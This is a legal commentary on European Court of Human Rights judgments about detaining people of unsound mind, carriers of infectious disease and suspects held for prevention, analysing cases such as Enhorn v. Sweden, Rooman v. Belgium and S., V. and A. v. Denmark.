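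This rule matters more for preventive detention than it might for other disputes, because patients in a secure hospital have few opportunities to show that they would behave well outside it, and their good behaviour inside may be due to the supervision. Many patients could never have met the burden of proof if it had stayed with them. The rule does not help much, though, if the state's experts all agree.

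An article in a forensic psychiatry journal, *Reid v. the United Kingdom* (2005), considered Hutchison Reid's case alongside similar challenges in Scotland and England, and concluded that the Convention had brought such patients little tangible benefit. That conclusion is harsh but understandable, because the judgment improved the procedure for seeking release without making his own release any more likely. In 1999, Scotland had changed its law to require sheriffs to refuse discharge if a restricted patient's disorder made continued detention in hospital necessary to protect the public from serious harm, whether or not the patient received medical treatment. An official review of Scottish mental health law criticised the change because it allowed patients to be kept in hospital when they no longer met the criteria for admission.

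### The original offence: *Denis and Irvine v. Belgium*

In *Denis and Irvine v. Belgium* (2021), the Grand Chamber had to decide whether the seriousness of an old offence affects continued confinement. Belgian courts had confined Jimmy Denis in 2007 for theft and Derek Irvine in 2002 for attempted aggravated burglary. Both men had severe mental disorders and were not held criminally responsible, so their confinement was a preventive measure rather than a sentence.

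When Denis and Irvine were confined, any criminal offence could lead to confinement. A Belgian law that took effect in October 2016 limits it to people whose offence harmed or threatened someone's physical or mental integrity. The government conceded that thefts like theirs would no longer be enough. Denis and Irvine asked for final discharge, arguing that their detention had lost its legal basis.

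By 14 votes to 3, the Court found no violation of Article 5(1). Sub-paragraph (e) does not require an offence, so the authorities need not consider how serious an offence was when they assess whether the disorder persists. They consider only the person's current mental health and the current risk. Both men accepted that they were still ill. Belgium's highest court had ruled that the old confinement orders remained valid and that the new law governed only how they were carried out and ended. The Grand Chamber considered this ruling neither arbitrary nor manifestly unreasonable.

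Judges Georgios Serghides and Gilberto Felici dissented. They argued that the majority had treated a preventive measure like a criminal sentence, which may stand even after a milder law is passed. In their view, a preventive measure must be justified at each review, so the authorities should have applied every condition in Belgian law at that time, including the new one. Otherwise, two people with similar disorders who had committed similar thefts could be treated differently only because a court had dealt with one of them before October 2016.

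Judge Darian Pavli, who also dissented, noticed a problem with the review. Under the new law, reviewers must consider whether a patient might "again" commit an offence against another person's integrity. Neither Denis nor Irvine had ever been charged with such an offence, so it was unclear how the question could apply to them.

The majority is right that the Convention does not require an offence. But detention must also comply with national law, and on that point the dissenters have the better argument. Belgium had decided that theft was too minor to justify such open-ended confinement, and it is difficult to see why that judgment should apply only to new cases. The Court did note that, at the most recent reviews, the Belgian authorities had found a high risk of violent crime. Denis's record shows how much such assessments can change. In October 2016, prison staff thought him rather unlikely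 to offend again. In January 2020, after two serious aggressive incidents in a hospital, he was assessed as highly likely to do so.

The men also complained about a rule that allowed final discharge only after three years of conditional release, even for a patient who had fully recovered. The Court said that this condition "seems in principle to thwart" the right under Article 5(4) to have a court end an unlawful detention. It still found no violation, again by 14 votes to 3, because the Belgian authorities had also refused discharge on the ground that neither man's disorder had stabilised sufficiently, which the men did not dispute.

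The Court also welcomed a 2019 change in Belgian case law, in which the Court of Cassation ruled that patients who are no longer ill or dangerous must receive their final discharge even if the three years are not over. The Grand Chamber therefore never decided whether a state could enforce such a waiting period against someone who had recovered. Its reasoning, together with *Johnson*, suggests that a state could not.

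### The right place and the right treatment

A state that has a good reason to confine someone must also choose a suitable place. In *Ashingdane v. the United Kingdom* (1985), the Court held that the place and conditions of a detention must bear some relationship to the ground for it. In principle, a state may therefore detain someone as a mental health patient only in a hospital, clinic or other appropriate institution. Leonard Ashingdane had remained in Broadmoor for about a year and a half after his doctors recommended moving him to an ordinary psychiatric hospital, because nursing staff there refused to accept patients like him. He lost because Broadmoor was also a psychiatric hospital, even though its regime was much stricter.

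For a long time the Court required little more than detention in a suitable institution. In *Winterwerp*, the applicant argued that Article 5(1)(e) gave him a right to appropriate treatment, so that he would not be detained longer than necessary. He complained that he saw his psychiatrist too rarely and too briefly and received too many tranquillisers. The Court ruled that the provision conferred no such right. As late as *Stanev*, the Grand Chamber repeated that, once the institution is appropriate, Article 5(1)(e) is not in principle concerned with treatment or conditions.

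This position was difficult to defend, because if detention may last only as long as the disorder, a state that leaves a treatable disorder untreated prolongs the detention. The Grand Chamber changed course in *Rooman v. Belgium* (2019). René Rooman spoke only German, and Belgium had kept him for years in an institution where he could get almost no psychiatric care in that language. The Court found that his detention had violated Article 5(1) until August 2017, when the authorities began to offer him suitable care. Niveau and colleagues summarise the current law as making suitable therapy a condition of lawful detention. Confinement must aim to treat or cure the patient and, where necessary, to reduce or manage the patient's dangerousness.

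*Rooman* does not overrule *Hutchison Reid*. A state may still confine someone whose disorder it cannot cure, but it can no longer refuse to try treatment because it is unlikely to work. Managing dangerousness counts as part of the therapeutic purpose. The anger management that Hutchison Reid dismissed as containment might well satisfy the newer rule, but merely locking someone in a room and supplying medication would not.

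In *M.A. v. Latvia*, decided in November 2025, the Court applied this rule to an ordinary prison. According to Solicitors Journal's *M.A. v. Latvia*, the applicant was serving four years for fraud, tax evasion and forgery, and she had epilepsy and an organic personality disorder. In 2021, during separate criminal proceedings, forensic psychiatrists concluded that her condition had worsened so much that she could not take part in a trial or serve a prison sentence. On 13 July a court in Riga ordered that she be placed in a psychiatric hospital for six months. The order took effect on 10 August, but she stayed in prison until 4 February 2022.

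Her conviction still stood, so Latvia could still rely on sub-paragraph (a), which covers detention after conviction. The Court accepted that both (a) and (e) applied, but it held that the purpose of her detention had changed from punishment to therapy on the day of the hospital order. An ordinary prison that offered only basic care, with no individual treatment programme, could not serve that purpose. The Court acknowledged that the authorities had diligently followed the procedure for releasing her from her sentence. But in September 2021 a second court had ordered a new psychiatric examination without explaining why, although the previous one dated from May. Pandemic restrictions added to the delay. The Court found a violation of Article 5(1) and awarded her €9,000.

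M.A. eventually reached a hospital, but a state may have no place available for a patient who is still dangerous. In Denis's case, Belgium's Court of Cassation accepted in February 2020 that inappropriate therapy could make his detention unlawful under the Convention, but held that this did not justify discharging him if he would endanger society. Four months later, a Brussels court awarded him €6,000 for having been held in prison without suitable therapy. By then he had obtained a place in a psychiatric centre. Article 5(4) requires a court to order release if a detention is unlawful, and it does not mention compensation as an alternative. But few judges will release someone they believe to be dangerous just because a hospital is full, and *Rooman* has not removed that dilemma. In his dissent in *Denis and Irvine*, Judge Pavli cited an April 2021 finding that Belgium was still holding several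 hundred such patients in unsuitable conditions in prison wings.

Treatment can also make it harder for a court to review a detention. In *Martinez Fernandez v. Hungary* (2025), a hospital detained an elderly woman with moderate dementia for six days and gave her tranquillisers for agitation. The Hungarian court's hearing lasted 17 minutes. *Martinez Fernandez v Hungary* (2025), a commentary by the London barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, reports the European Court's concern that sedation can prevent judges from properly assessing a patient's mental state and patients from taking part. The Court saw no evidence that anyone in Hungary had considered this. The woman's court-appointed guardian had not visited her before the hearing and simply supported the hospital's request. The Court found a violation of Article 5(1)(e).

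### Sixty years of cases

These judgments are a small selection, and Niveau and colleagues tried to survey the whole field. They searched HUDOC, the Court's public database, for the period from 1 January 1960 to 31 December 2019, using its keywords for "persons of unsound mind" and for "alcoholics" under Article 5(1)(e). After removing duplicates in different languages, they had 174 cases from 31 countries, made up of 118 judgments and 56 decisions on whether the Court could hear a complaint. That is about one in 280 of the judgments and decisions they counted in that period. Of the 56 decisions, 25 rejected the complaint entirely, 15 admitted part of it and 16 admitted all of it.

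For the 26 cases the Court classifies as most important, they also looked up how governments had responded. They found that Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Germany, Iceland, the Netherlands, Romania and the United Kingdom had changed their laws on psychiatric commitment as a direct result of judgments. The changes concerned the conditions for committing someone, the right to appeal, the length of proceedings, and living conditions and treatment. In their view, every change improved patients' rights. They describe Russia, by contrast, as notorious for changing nothing.

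Niveau and colleagues do not report how often the Court found a violation, so their study cannot show whether states usually win these cases. Some of its figures are also unreliable. They divide the 118 judgments into four levels of importance, but their counts for these levels add up to 173, which suggests that they included the decisions. They also count 45 countries bound by the Convention, when there were 47 at the time.

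The search has limits too. It depends on how the Court's staff tagged each case, and it includes disputes about drunkenness unrelated to psychiatric hospitals. The study warns against ranking countries by their number of cases, because population, years of membership and access to good lawyers all affect it. A country may have few judgments against it only because its patients never find a lawyer. Changes in legislation are also an incomplete measure of success. Belgium is on the list of countries that reformed their laws, but Denis was in a Belgian prison waiting for a hospital place when the study period ended.

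## Isolation as a last resort: Enhorn v. Sweden

A blood test can establish an infection more reliably than a psychiatrist can diagnose a mental disorder. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), both sides accepted that Eie Enhorn carried HIV and that the virus was dangerous. They disagreed about what he would do if free and whether Sweden had to confine him in a hospital to protect others.

### Five missed appointments

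Enhorn learned in 1994 that he had HIV and had infected a man of 19. Their sexual contact had begun in 1990. As the European Court of Human Rights recounted in its judgment, a county medical officer gave him instructions on 1 September 1994 under a Swedish law, the 1988 Infectious Diseases Act. He had to:

- tell sexual partners about his infection beforehand and use a condom;
- avoid drinking so much that his judgment suffered and he put others at risk;
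- tell his dentist about the infection, and any medical staff who examined or treated him;
- give no blood, organs or sperm;
- see his physician again and keep his appointments with the medical officer.

Enhorn kept four appointments that autumn and received two home visits, but he missed five appointments in October and November. In February 1995 the medical officer asked the County Administrative Court to isolate him in a hospital. As far as the judgment shows, the only instruction he had broken by then was the one to keep his appointments.

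The medical officer told the court that Enhorn might not currently be sexually active but was likely to have sex when the opportunity arose, preferably with younger men. The officer thought Enhorn would not change unless he saw a psychiatrist, which none of the instructions required. Enhorn answered that he had hardly had any sexual relationships since learning of his infection and would in future have them only with people who also had HIV. He did not want to see a psychiatrist or the medical officer but intended to visit his own physician every month. On 16 February the court ordered up to three months of compulsory isolation.

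### A fifth of the time in hospital

Enhorn did not report to the hospital, so the police took him there in March. He ran away five times. The court kept extending the order by six months at a time, whether he was in the hospital or not.

| In hospital | Days | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March to 25 April 1995 | 40 | He ran away, then contacted the police, who returned him in June |
| 11 June to 27 September 1995 | 108 | He ran away, and the police found him eight months later |
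| 28 May to 6 November 1996 | 162 | He ran away and came back by himself after ten days |
| 16 November 1996 to 26 February 1997 | 102 | He ran away and stayed at large for two years |
| 26 February to 12 June 1999 | 106 | He ran away and did not return |

These periods add up to 518 days. The orders were in force for about 2,490 days, from 16 February 1995 to 12 December 2001, so Enhorn was confined for about a fifth of that time.

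The Swedish courts had the most evidence about Enhorn in the spring of 1999, after his two years at large. He told the County Administrative Court that he had had no sexual relations in that time. The owner of a farm hostel, where he had lived for much of it under a false name, testified that he had bothered nobody and had formed no personal relationships. Enhorn said that he drank about six strong beers a week, while the owner estimated four to six cans a day. The medical officer confirmed that Enhorn had sought medical treatment twice and mentioned his infection both times. During an earlier escape, he had failed to mention it three times when seeking treatment.

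The psychiatrists gave the court little help in assessing the risk that Enhorn would infect others. In 1996, one at the hospital diagnosed a paranoid personality disorder and alcohol abuse, and wrote that the chances of reducing the risk through longer isolation had "not yet completely vanished". By 1999 he saw no progress. Another, whom Enhorn had consulted himself, agreed about the personality disorder but considered him odd rather than mentally ill. He thought people could only guess at the risk of infection, and that Enhorn's behaviour while at large was the best indication.

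The County Administrative Court extended the isolation. It noted that Enhorn had lived a very secluded life in hiding, obviously because he feared discovery, and thought he would probably be unable to control his sexual behaviour when he drank. He ran away again in June, and his appeals failed. Swedish courts kept renewing the order for two and a half years while nobody could find him. In December 2001 the County Administrative Court refused to renew it because his whereabouts were unknown and it had no information about his behaviour or health, although this had been just as true at the earlier renewals. The authorities learned where he was in 2002, and the medical officer then saw no reason to isolate him.

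### The man in the sobering-up centre

The rule that decided Enhorn's case comes from *Witold Litwa v. Poland* (2000), which concerned a much shorter detention. Litwa was blind in one eye and could see very little with the other. In May 1994 he went to a post office in Kraków, found his boxes there open and empty, and complained. The clerks called the police and alleged that he was drunk and offensive. The police took him to a sobering-up centre, which held him for six and a half hours.

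A doctor there noted a smell of alcohol, an unsteady walk and blurred speech, and recorded moderate intoxication, although Litwa was lucid. He refused a breath test. An acquaintance who had spent the previous hour with him later declared before a notary that Litwa had not been drunk at all and had raised his voice only because about 200 customers were making noise.

Article 5(1)(e) allows the detention of "alcoholics", but nobody had diagnosed Litwa as one. The Court gave the word its own meaning, which includes people whose drunken behaviour threatens public order or themselves. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide to Article 5, a state still may not detain someone merely for having drunk alcohol. This reading still gives the police power over many people, and the Court limited that power by allowing detention only as a last resort.

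In Litwa's case the milder measures were easy to identify because the Polish statute listed them. The police could have taken him home or to a public health-care establishment. The Court found a violation of Article 5(1) because the authorities had not shown that they had considered anything less severe than detention. This was a modest requirement, since the police only had to consider whether Litwa, who was moderately drunk and had poor eyesight, could go home.

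### The two Enhorn criteria

When Enhorn's case reached Strasbourg, the Court had hardly any case law on detention for infectious disease. Sweden suggested applying the Winterwerp criteria, the three conditions for detaining a person of unsound mind. The Court compared his situation with both psychiatric detention and the detention of alcoholics, and then set two criteria in paragraph 44 of its judgment:

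1. The spread of the disease must be dangerous to public health or safety.
2. Detaining the infected person must be the last resort for preventing that spread, because the authorities have considered less severe measures and found them insufficient to protect the public.

If either criterion is no longer met, the state loses its basis for the detention. The Court took this rule from *Winterwerp*, where confinement is valid only while the disorder persists. It took the last-resort requirement from *Litwa*.

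The combination protects carriers of disease better than Sweden's suggestion would have. Nobody could expect Enhorn's HIV infection to go away, so a rule that allowed detention for as long as the infection lasted could have kept him in hospital for life. Under the Enhorn criteria, detention must end as soon as a milder measure would be enough, even if the infection persists.

The first criterion is easier to meet than it may look because it concerns the disease, not the person who has it. HIV was dangerous whether or not Enhorn ever had sex again. Facts about Enhorn himself, including his conduct, drinking and willingness to cooperate, therefore belong under the last-resort criterion.

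The Court could have chosen a stricter test from the international standards it set out in the judgment. United Nations guidelines of 1998 rejected isolation based only on someone's HIV status and allowed restrictions on liberty only in exceptional cases, involving objective judgments about "deliberate and dangerous behaviour". The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers had gone further in 1989, recommending that health authorities not isolate people with HIV at all. Sweden abstained when the Committee adopted that recommendation and declared that it would not consider itself bound by it. The Court did not rely on either document in its reasoning.

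### How Sweden lost

The parties agreed that the first criterion was met, so the case depended on the second. Sweden argued that it had tried voluntary measures without success from September 1994 to February 1995. It also pointed to Enhorn's personality, his preference for teenage boys, the young man he had infected, and his refusal to cooperate with the hospital. Sweden added that the staff might have helped him change and released him sooner if he had not run away so often.

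The Court observed that Sweden had given no example of a milder measure its authorities had considered between 16 February 1995 and 12 December 2001. It then compared Enhorn's conduct with the instructions of 1994. He had missed appointments, and he had concealed his infection from medical staff during one escape but disclosed it during a later one. Nobody had told him to give up alcohol altogether, have treatment for alcoholism or see a psychiatrist. Although he had been at large for most of the period, the Court saw no evidence that he had infected anyone, had sex without warning his partner, or had sex at all. There was also no sign that he had infected the young man intentionally or through gross neglect, which would have been a crime in Sweden.

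The Swedish courts had heard a great deal about Enhorn's drinking and his personality disorder, which made him look more dangerous. But they had not detained him as an alcoholic or as a person of unsound mind, and had not applied the conditions for doing so. The Court's remarks about alcohol and psychiatry matter beyond this case because a state that detains someone to prevent infection has to justify the detention on that ground, and cannot make up for a weak case with suspicions relevant to a different ground.

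All seven judges found a violation of Article 5(1). They held that the isolation had not been a last resort, and that the authorities had failed to strike a fair balance between preventing the spread of HIV and Enhorn's liberty by keeping the order in force for almost seven years. Enhorn had claimed 400,000 Swedish kronor, about €44,300, partly because he had spent years in hiding. The Court awarded him €12,000, plus €2,083 for costs.

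The result seems right, but the evidence about Enhorn's conduct while he was at large is weaker than the judgment suggests. People can carry HIV for years before anyone discovers it, so an infection might have gone unnoticed. Enhorn replied that Sweden had an advanced system for registering the spread of disease, which reduces this doubt but doesn't remove it. The Swedish court also had a point about his seclusion, since a man hiding from the police may well live more cautiously than he would in the open. These doubts would matter more if Enhorn had needed to prove that he was harmless, but Sweden had to justify the detention.

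Uncomfortably, Enhorn could point to years of apparently safe behaviour only because he had escaped from the hospital where the courts had ordered him to stay. Supervised release could have given the authorities the same evidence lawfully, and it would have been a milder measure than detention. Nothing in the judgment indicates that they considered it.

The judgment also leaves it unclear when the detention became unlawful. The medical officer had tried instructions, appointments and home visits for five months before the first order, so Sweden's argument about voluntary measures has some force for the first three months of detention. The Court's criticism concerned the period after that order, yet it found that the whole detention breached Article 5(1) and did not consider the first hospital stay separately.

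### Judge Costa's objections

Judge Jean-Paul Costa, who presided over the case, agreed that there had been a violation but was dissatisfied with the Court's reasons. The Court had said that less severe measures were available but had not identified any. Costa thought it should have done so by pointing to the instructions Enhorn received before his isolation.

Costa was right about the omission. A medical officer who reads the judgment to find out what to try before asking for isolation will learn only that Sweden did not try enough. But his own example is poor, because the authorities had tried the instructions first and Enhorn had broken one of them. There were better examples in the evidence. The medical officer could have added treatment for alcohol abuse or meetings with a psychiatrist to the instructions. In 1999 a court could have released Enhorn under the supervision of doctors he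 trusted, since he had by then agreed to consult two physicians of his own choice. This might not have worked. He told one of the physicians that he would gladly continue their talks, but not as part of a plan with the medical officer, because he would be ashamed to give up the fight.

The Court may have had a reason for not naming a less severe measure that would have sufficed. The authorities had to show that they had considered alternatives, and Sweden had offered no examples, so the judges could decide the case without designing a programme for Enhorn. If they had named a measure, other states might have treated it as sufficient for very different patients. This approach works for deciding a complaint years later, but it gives little help to people who must decide at the time whether to isolate someone.

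Costa also criticised Sweden for contradicting itself. If Enhorn was so dangerous, why had the authorities apparently made no great effort to find him? And if there was no established risk that he would infect anyone, why did they extend the order for two and a half years after 1999?

Sweden could have answered the first of these questions in part, because the courts that issued the orders did not carry out the search, and the authorities may still have thought Enhorn dangerous even though they failed to find him. Even so, Costa's point is more persuasive than much of the majority's reasoning, because it lets a judge check the state's claim about danger against the state's own behaviour without guessing what Enhorn would do. It also explains why the later orders were objectionable even though they did not confine him, since they obliged him to stay in hiding.

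Costa would have limited isolation for disease more generally. He feared that systematic confinement would turn carriers into outcasts, and he accepted confinement only for limited periods, where the disease is curable and people spread it unintentionally. For example, he did not think that placing a tuberculosis patient in a sanatorium was in principle contrary to Article 5. Sexually transmitted diseases normally do not meet the last condition, since a person who knows about the infection can choose whether to take precautions.

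The distinction between intentional and unintentional spread is useful. Someone with infectious tuberculosis may infect others just by breathing near them, so their promise to behave responsibly gives less protection than the same promise from someone with HIV. The authorities would still have to consider supervised treatment at home before confining the patient, and end the confinement once it was no longer needed to protect others. Costa's requirement that the disease be curable, which the Court did not adopt, is harder to defend. It would forbid a state to isolate the carrier of a deadly airborne disease that doctors could not cure, when the public might need protection most.

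### Judge Cabral Barreto's objection to fair balance

Judge Ireneu Cabral Barreto wrote separately for a different reason. He agreed that Enhorn's isolation had not been a last resort and would have based the violation on that alone. He distanced himself from the additional finding about fair balance because that kind of review might leave states a "margin of appreciation", the latitude the Court gives national authorities in applying many other rights. He considered such latitude incompatible with the importance the Court has attached to Article 5's safeguards since *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961).

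The Court had already found that Enhorn's isolation was not a last resort, so it did not need fair balance to decide in his favour, though it gave this as a further reason. Fair balance would matter more in the case of a carrier who refuses every precaution. The authorities might then be able to show, year after year, that nothing milder would work. The last-resort criterion would never require release as long as the danger continued, and fair balance would be the only one of these tests that could limit how long the detention lasted.

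A Swedish parliamentary committee had proposed a simpler limit in March 1999. It recommended that compulsory isolation be used only in exceptional circumstances and, partly because of Article 5, that it end permanently after three months. Under that rule, Enhorn's isolation would have ended in the summer of 1995. The government had not presented a bill on the proposal by the time of the judgment. The Court mentioned the committee's report but set no maximum of its own, which leaves states with more flexibility and detainees with less certainty than the proposal would have.

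Cabral Barreto's fear was reasonable, because a court could also use balancing to justify a detention. A government might concede that a milder measure was available but argue that the public interest outweighed one person's liberty. *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017) makes this argument difficult, because it held that balancing cannot replace one of the six grounds. Fair balance therefore has a role only after the state has established a ground and shown that detention is the last resort, and its only possible effect then is to make the detention unlawful.

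It is also unclear how much of the fair-balance test is left. In the 2025 edition of the guide, the European Court of Human Rights' registry gives the two Enhorn criteria as the test for infectious disease and does not mention fair balance. A detainee can probably still argue that a necessary detention has lasted too long, but would have to rely on the general ban on arbitrariness, which covers disproportionate detention.

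### The two tests compared

| | Unsound mind (Winterwerp criteria) | Infectious disease (Enhorn criteria) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A true mental disorder, which objective medical expertise must show | An infection; the criteria set no separate standard of proof |
| Seriousness | The disorder must be of a kind or degree that warrants confinement | The spread of the disease must endanger public health or safety |
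| Milder measures | Not a separate criterion, but detention must be necessary | Detention must be the last resort |
| End of detention | When the disorder no longer persists, with some time for an orderly release | When either criterion is no longer met |
| Treatment | The state must offer suitable therapy | Not among the criteria |

A weakness of the Enhorn criteria is that they set no standard of proof. Laboratories can confirm an infection, but the authorities in Enhorn's case also had to predict his sexual behaviour, and the experts disagreed about how he would behave. The Court did not require objective expertise for predicting whether a carrier will infect others, although this is at least as uncertain as a psychiatric diagnosis.

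The two tests also differ on treatment. Swedish law entitled Enhorn to support, daily time outdoors and encouragement to change his way of life, but the Court did not make any of these a condition of lawful isolation. Psychiatric patients gained their right to suitable therapy only in 2019, and the Court has not yet extended it to carriers of disease.

### Whether last resort applies to mental disorder

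The Court has made last resort part of the law on psychiatric detention, although it is not among the three Winterwerp criteria, which are 21 years older than *Litwa*. In *Enhorn*, before turning to disease, the Court stated the last-resort rule for detention under sub-paragraph (e) in general, which includes the detention of persons of unsound mind. The guide now adds to the second Winterwerp criterion that the authorities must show that the deprivation of liberty was "necessary in the circumstances". The Court used the same phrase in *Litwa* to explain why the authorities must consider milder measures first.

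Recent decisions also show this. In the 2025 case of the Madrid man whom a judge committed to psychiatric care after a hearing by Zoom, one of the defects was that the judge had not explained why outpatient treatment was impossible. The Court had similarly asked whether Sweden could have used a less severe measure than isolating Enhorn.

The Court does not always ask so directly whether a milder measure would be enough. In *Hutchison Reid v. the United Kingdom* (2003), it relied on the man's disorder and the very high risk that he would commit another offence. A finding that a patient's disorder is grave enough to warrant confinement may already imply that life outside the hospital would be too dangerous, and the judges may see little reason to go through the alternatives one by one. But a serious diagnosis does not rule out outpatient care or supervised accommodation, so whether the disorder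 is grave enough and whether a milder measure would be enough ought to remain separate questions. The best reading of the cases is that a state must consider milder measures before it detains someone of unsound mind, and that the Court checks this less consistently than it did in *Enhorn*.

The last-resort rule does not apply to every ground in Article 5(1), so how strictly the Court examines alternatives depends on the ground the government chooses. According to the guide, placing a child in a closed institution for educational supervision must be a last resort. But a state that detains an adult foreigner for deportation does not have to show under Article 5 that the detention is necessary to prevent an offence or an escape. The authorities need only pursue the deportation, act in good faith and hold the person no longer than that purpose reasonably requires. If a child is detained with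 its parents before removal, the detention must again be a last resort.

### Covid-19 and the limits of the Enhorn criteria

Costa expected epidemics to bring more applications like Enhorn's, but *Enhorn* is still the only judgment that the guide cites for the disease criteria. The Court could have developed them during the Covid-19 pandemic, but in *Terheş v. Romania* (2021) it decided that Article 5 did not apply to a general lockdown.

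From 24 March to 14 May 2020, Romania prohibited everyone from leaving home except for reasons such as work, essential shopping, urgent medical care, farming and short individual exercise near the home. People had to carry a document stating their reason, and the police could fine them for breaches. Cristian-Vasile Terheş, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, had no symptoms and no known contact with an infected person. He complained that the state had detained him for 52 days to prevent the spread of disease, without an individual decision or a court order.

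The Court first had to decide whether the lockdown deprived Terheş of his liberty or only restricted his movement. According to its press release, *The lockdown ordered by the authorities to tackle the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), it held that the measure could not be equated with house arrest and unanimously declared his complaint inadmissible. According to the German broadcaster DW, the Court noted that the authorities had not kept him under individual surveillance, that he had not claimed he had to live in a cramped space, and that he had not lost all social contact.

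This outcome is defensible, since Terheş could go out every day for ordinary purposes and Enhorn could not leave the hospital alone. However, a post on Strasbourg Observers (2021), a blog about the Court, criticised the reasoning. It objected that the judges had compared the lockdown with an "under-developed" idea of house arrest and ignored the lockdown's lack of safeguards. The post argued that a twelve-hour curfew with few safeguards may be a deprivation of liberty even if a curfew of the same length elsewhere was not.

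The facts give this objection some support. Terheş asked a Bucharest court for his immediate release on 7 May 2020, and it scheduled the first hearing for 12 June, four weeks after the lockdown had ended. In cases about migrants in transit zones, the Court does consider procedural protection when it decides whether there was a deprivation of liberty. But it would be odd to give safeguards too much weight in that decision, because Article 5 is itself supposed to provide them, and because the speed of a hearing does not change how closely a person is confined.

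More importantly, the Court therefore never asked whether the lockdown was a last resort. The Enhorn criteria apply only to deprivations of liberty, however many people a measure affects. Terheş might have relied on freedom of movement under Article 2 of Protocol No. 4, but he expressly limited his application to Article 5(1)(e).

Other applicants have since complained to the Court about pandemic measures. A chapter by the legal scholar Stoyanova (2024) lists *Pešić v. Serbia* and *Bado v. Slovakia* among the cases on restrictions of movement. The Court notified both governments of the complaints in 2023. The chapter also lists *Árus v. Romania* (2023), which concerned a requirement to wear a mask in public.

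*Terheş* also left open whether a state may detain people who are not known to be infected. Quarantine often confines healthy people because they have been near someone ill. The second Enhorn criterion refers to "the person infected", which suggests that the detainee must have an infection. The text of Article 5(1)(e) is wider, since it allows the detention of "persons for the prevention of the spreading of infectious diseases" and does not require them to have the disease.

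## Why danger alone is not a ground for detention

Article 5(1)(e) lets a state confine a vagrant or an alcoholic, who may be only slightly dangerous. In *Guzzardi v. Italy* (1980), the Court rejected Italy's argument that a state can therefore also confine a healthy person who is much more dangerous.

### A "monied vagrant" on Asinara

Italian law allowed the authorities to hold Michele Guzzardi, a suspected member of the mafia, for two years while he awaited trial. On 8 February 1975, the day that period ended, they took him to Asinara, a small island off Sardinia, under a court order for compulsory residence. The order was separate from the criminal case against him and relied on a law about people strongly suspected of belonging to mafia-type associations.

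He stayed on the island for more than sixteen months. He could move around an area of about 2.5 square kilometres, and his wife and son lived with him for most of the time. But he had to stay indoors at night and report to the authorities twice a day, and he met few people besides his family, other suspects and the police. By eleven votes to seven, the European Court of Human Rights held that these conditions together deprived him of his liberty.

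Italy argued that mafiosi were vagrants and "something else besides", because they had no visible occupation and nobody could tell where their money came from. At an earlier hearing, its representative had called Guzzardi "a monied vagrant". Italy said that no treaty could be expected to mention the mafia, a typically Italian phenomenon, but that it was absurd to read Article 5 as allowing the detention of vagrants but not of presumed mafiosi.

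The Court held unanimously that sub-paragraph (e) did not cover him. The Italian authorities had never treated him as a vagrant, and the Milan police chief had written that neither poverty nor vagrancy explained his crimes. His way of life also did not fit the ordinary meaning of "vagrant", and exceptions to the right to liberty must be read narrowly.

In paragraph 98 of the judgment, the Court also reasoned that the power to detain vagrants does not imply a power to detain anyone who may be more dangerous, because sub-paragraph (e) is partly meant to serve the interests of the people it lists.

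This answer is only partly convincing, because the later tests give the detainee's own interests little weight. A better reason to reject Italy's argument is that it would have made the closed list of grounds pointless. If being more dangerous than a vagrant were enough, the state could detain almost any suspected criminal without proving an offence or a disorder.

### Why the other grounds did not help Italy

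The Court then considered grounds that Italy had not relied on. Sub-paragraph (a) requires a conviction, but the order was a preventive measure based on signs of "a propensity to crime". Sub-paragraph (b) allows detention to make someone fulfil a specific and concrete legal obligation, but the Italian laws imposed only general ones.

Sub-paragraph (c) covers detention reasonably considered necessary to prevent "an offence", and the Court took the singular to mean a concrete and specific offence. A state therefore cannot use this ground for a policy of general prevention against people with a continuing propensity to crime. In later judgments, the Court explained that the offence must be specific especially in its place, time and victims.

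Six of the eighteen judges disagreed about sub-paragraph (c), and the overall finding of a violation passed by only ten votes to eight. Judge Denise Bindschedler-Robert pointed out in her dissent that the narrow reading has a paradoxical result: a state may detain someone presumed to have committed an occasional crime, but not a member of a criminal association, who is especially dangerous because evidence of the association's crimes is so hard to obtain.

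Her paradox is real, but it also counts against her conclusion, because the authorities are more likely to suspect the wrong person when evidence is hard to obtain. The judgment still left Italy free to supervise suspects under milder conditions, since compulsory residence does not in itself deprive anyone of liberty. In July 1976 Italy moved Guzzardi to Force, a town on the mainland, and the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, rejected his complaint about his life there.

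### Seven hours in Copenhagen

For decades it was unclear whether sub-paragraph (c) allowed purely preventive detention. In *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), the Court treated the prevention of an offence as a separate reason for detention, provided the authorities meant to bring the detainee before a judge. In *Ciulla v. Italy* (1989), it said that sub-paragraph (c) applied only in connection with criminal proceedings, and it repeated this in *Ostendorf v. Germany* (2013), a case about a football supporter. Under that reading, the police could use the sub-paragraph only against someone already suspected of an offence, which might include a punishable act of preparation.

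The Grand Chamber returned to the question in *S., V. and A. v. Denmark* (2018). On 10 October 2009, Denmark played Sweden at football in Copenhagen, and the police had intelligence that supporters from both countries planned to fight. The police first talked to the groups. After the first large brawl broke out at 3.41 p.m., they turned back about fifty Danish supporters who were walking towards it.

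Officers detained V. and A. at 3.50 p.m. as leaders of the group. Almost an hour later, a man told two officers that he had overheard S. calling friends to arrange a fight outside the Tivoli Gardens, and they detained S. too. None of the three was charged. The police held S. for 7 hours and 21 minutes, V. for 7 hours and 37 minutes, and A. for 7 hours and 44 minutes. Under Danish law, such detention should not exceed six hours "where possible".

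The Court returned to its approach in *Lawless* and accepted that a state may detain someone to prevent an offence even outside criminal proceedings. It relied on the wording of sub-paragraph (c) and on a statement in a report from the drafting of the Convention that an arrest might be necessary before the person's conduct amounted to a crime. It also allowed some flexibility in the duty to bring the detainee before a judge, because otherwise the police might have to hold someone after the danger had passed, just to wait for a hearing.

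In return, the Court set strict conditions:

- The offence must be concrete and specific, particularly in its place, time and victims.
- It must be serious, and involve danger to life and limb or significant material damage.
- The authorities must show convincingly that the person would in all likelihood have taken part in it.
- Detention must be the last resort.
- The authorities must monitor the risk and release the person as soon as it has passed.
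- They must release the person within hours rather than days, or else bring the person promptly before a judge.
- The person must be able to claim compensation if the detention was unlawful.

The Court found, by fifteen votes to two, that Denmark had met these conditions. The police had tried dialogue first and detained only the people they believed were instigators, leaving about 44 members of the group free in the side street. They released the three men once the city centre was quiet.

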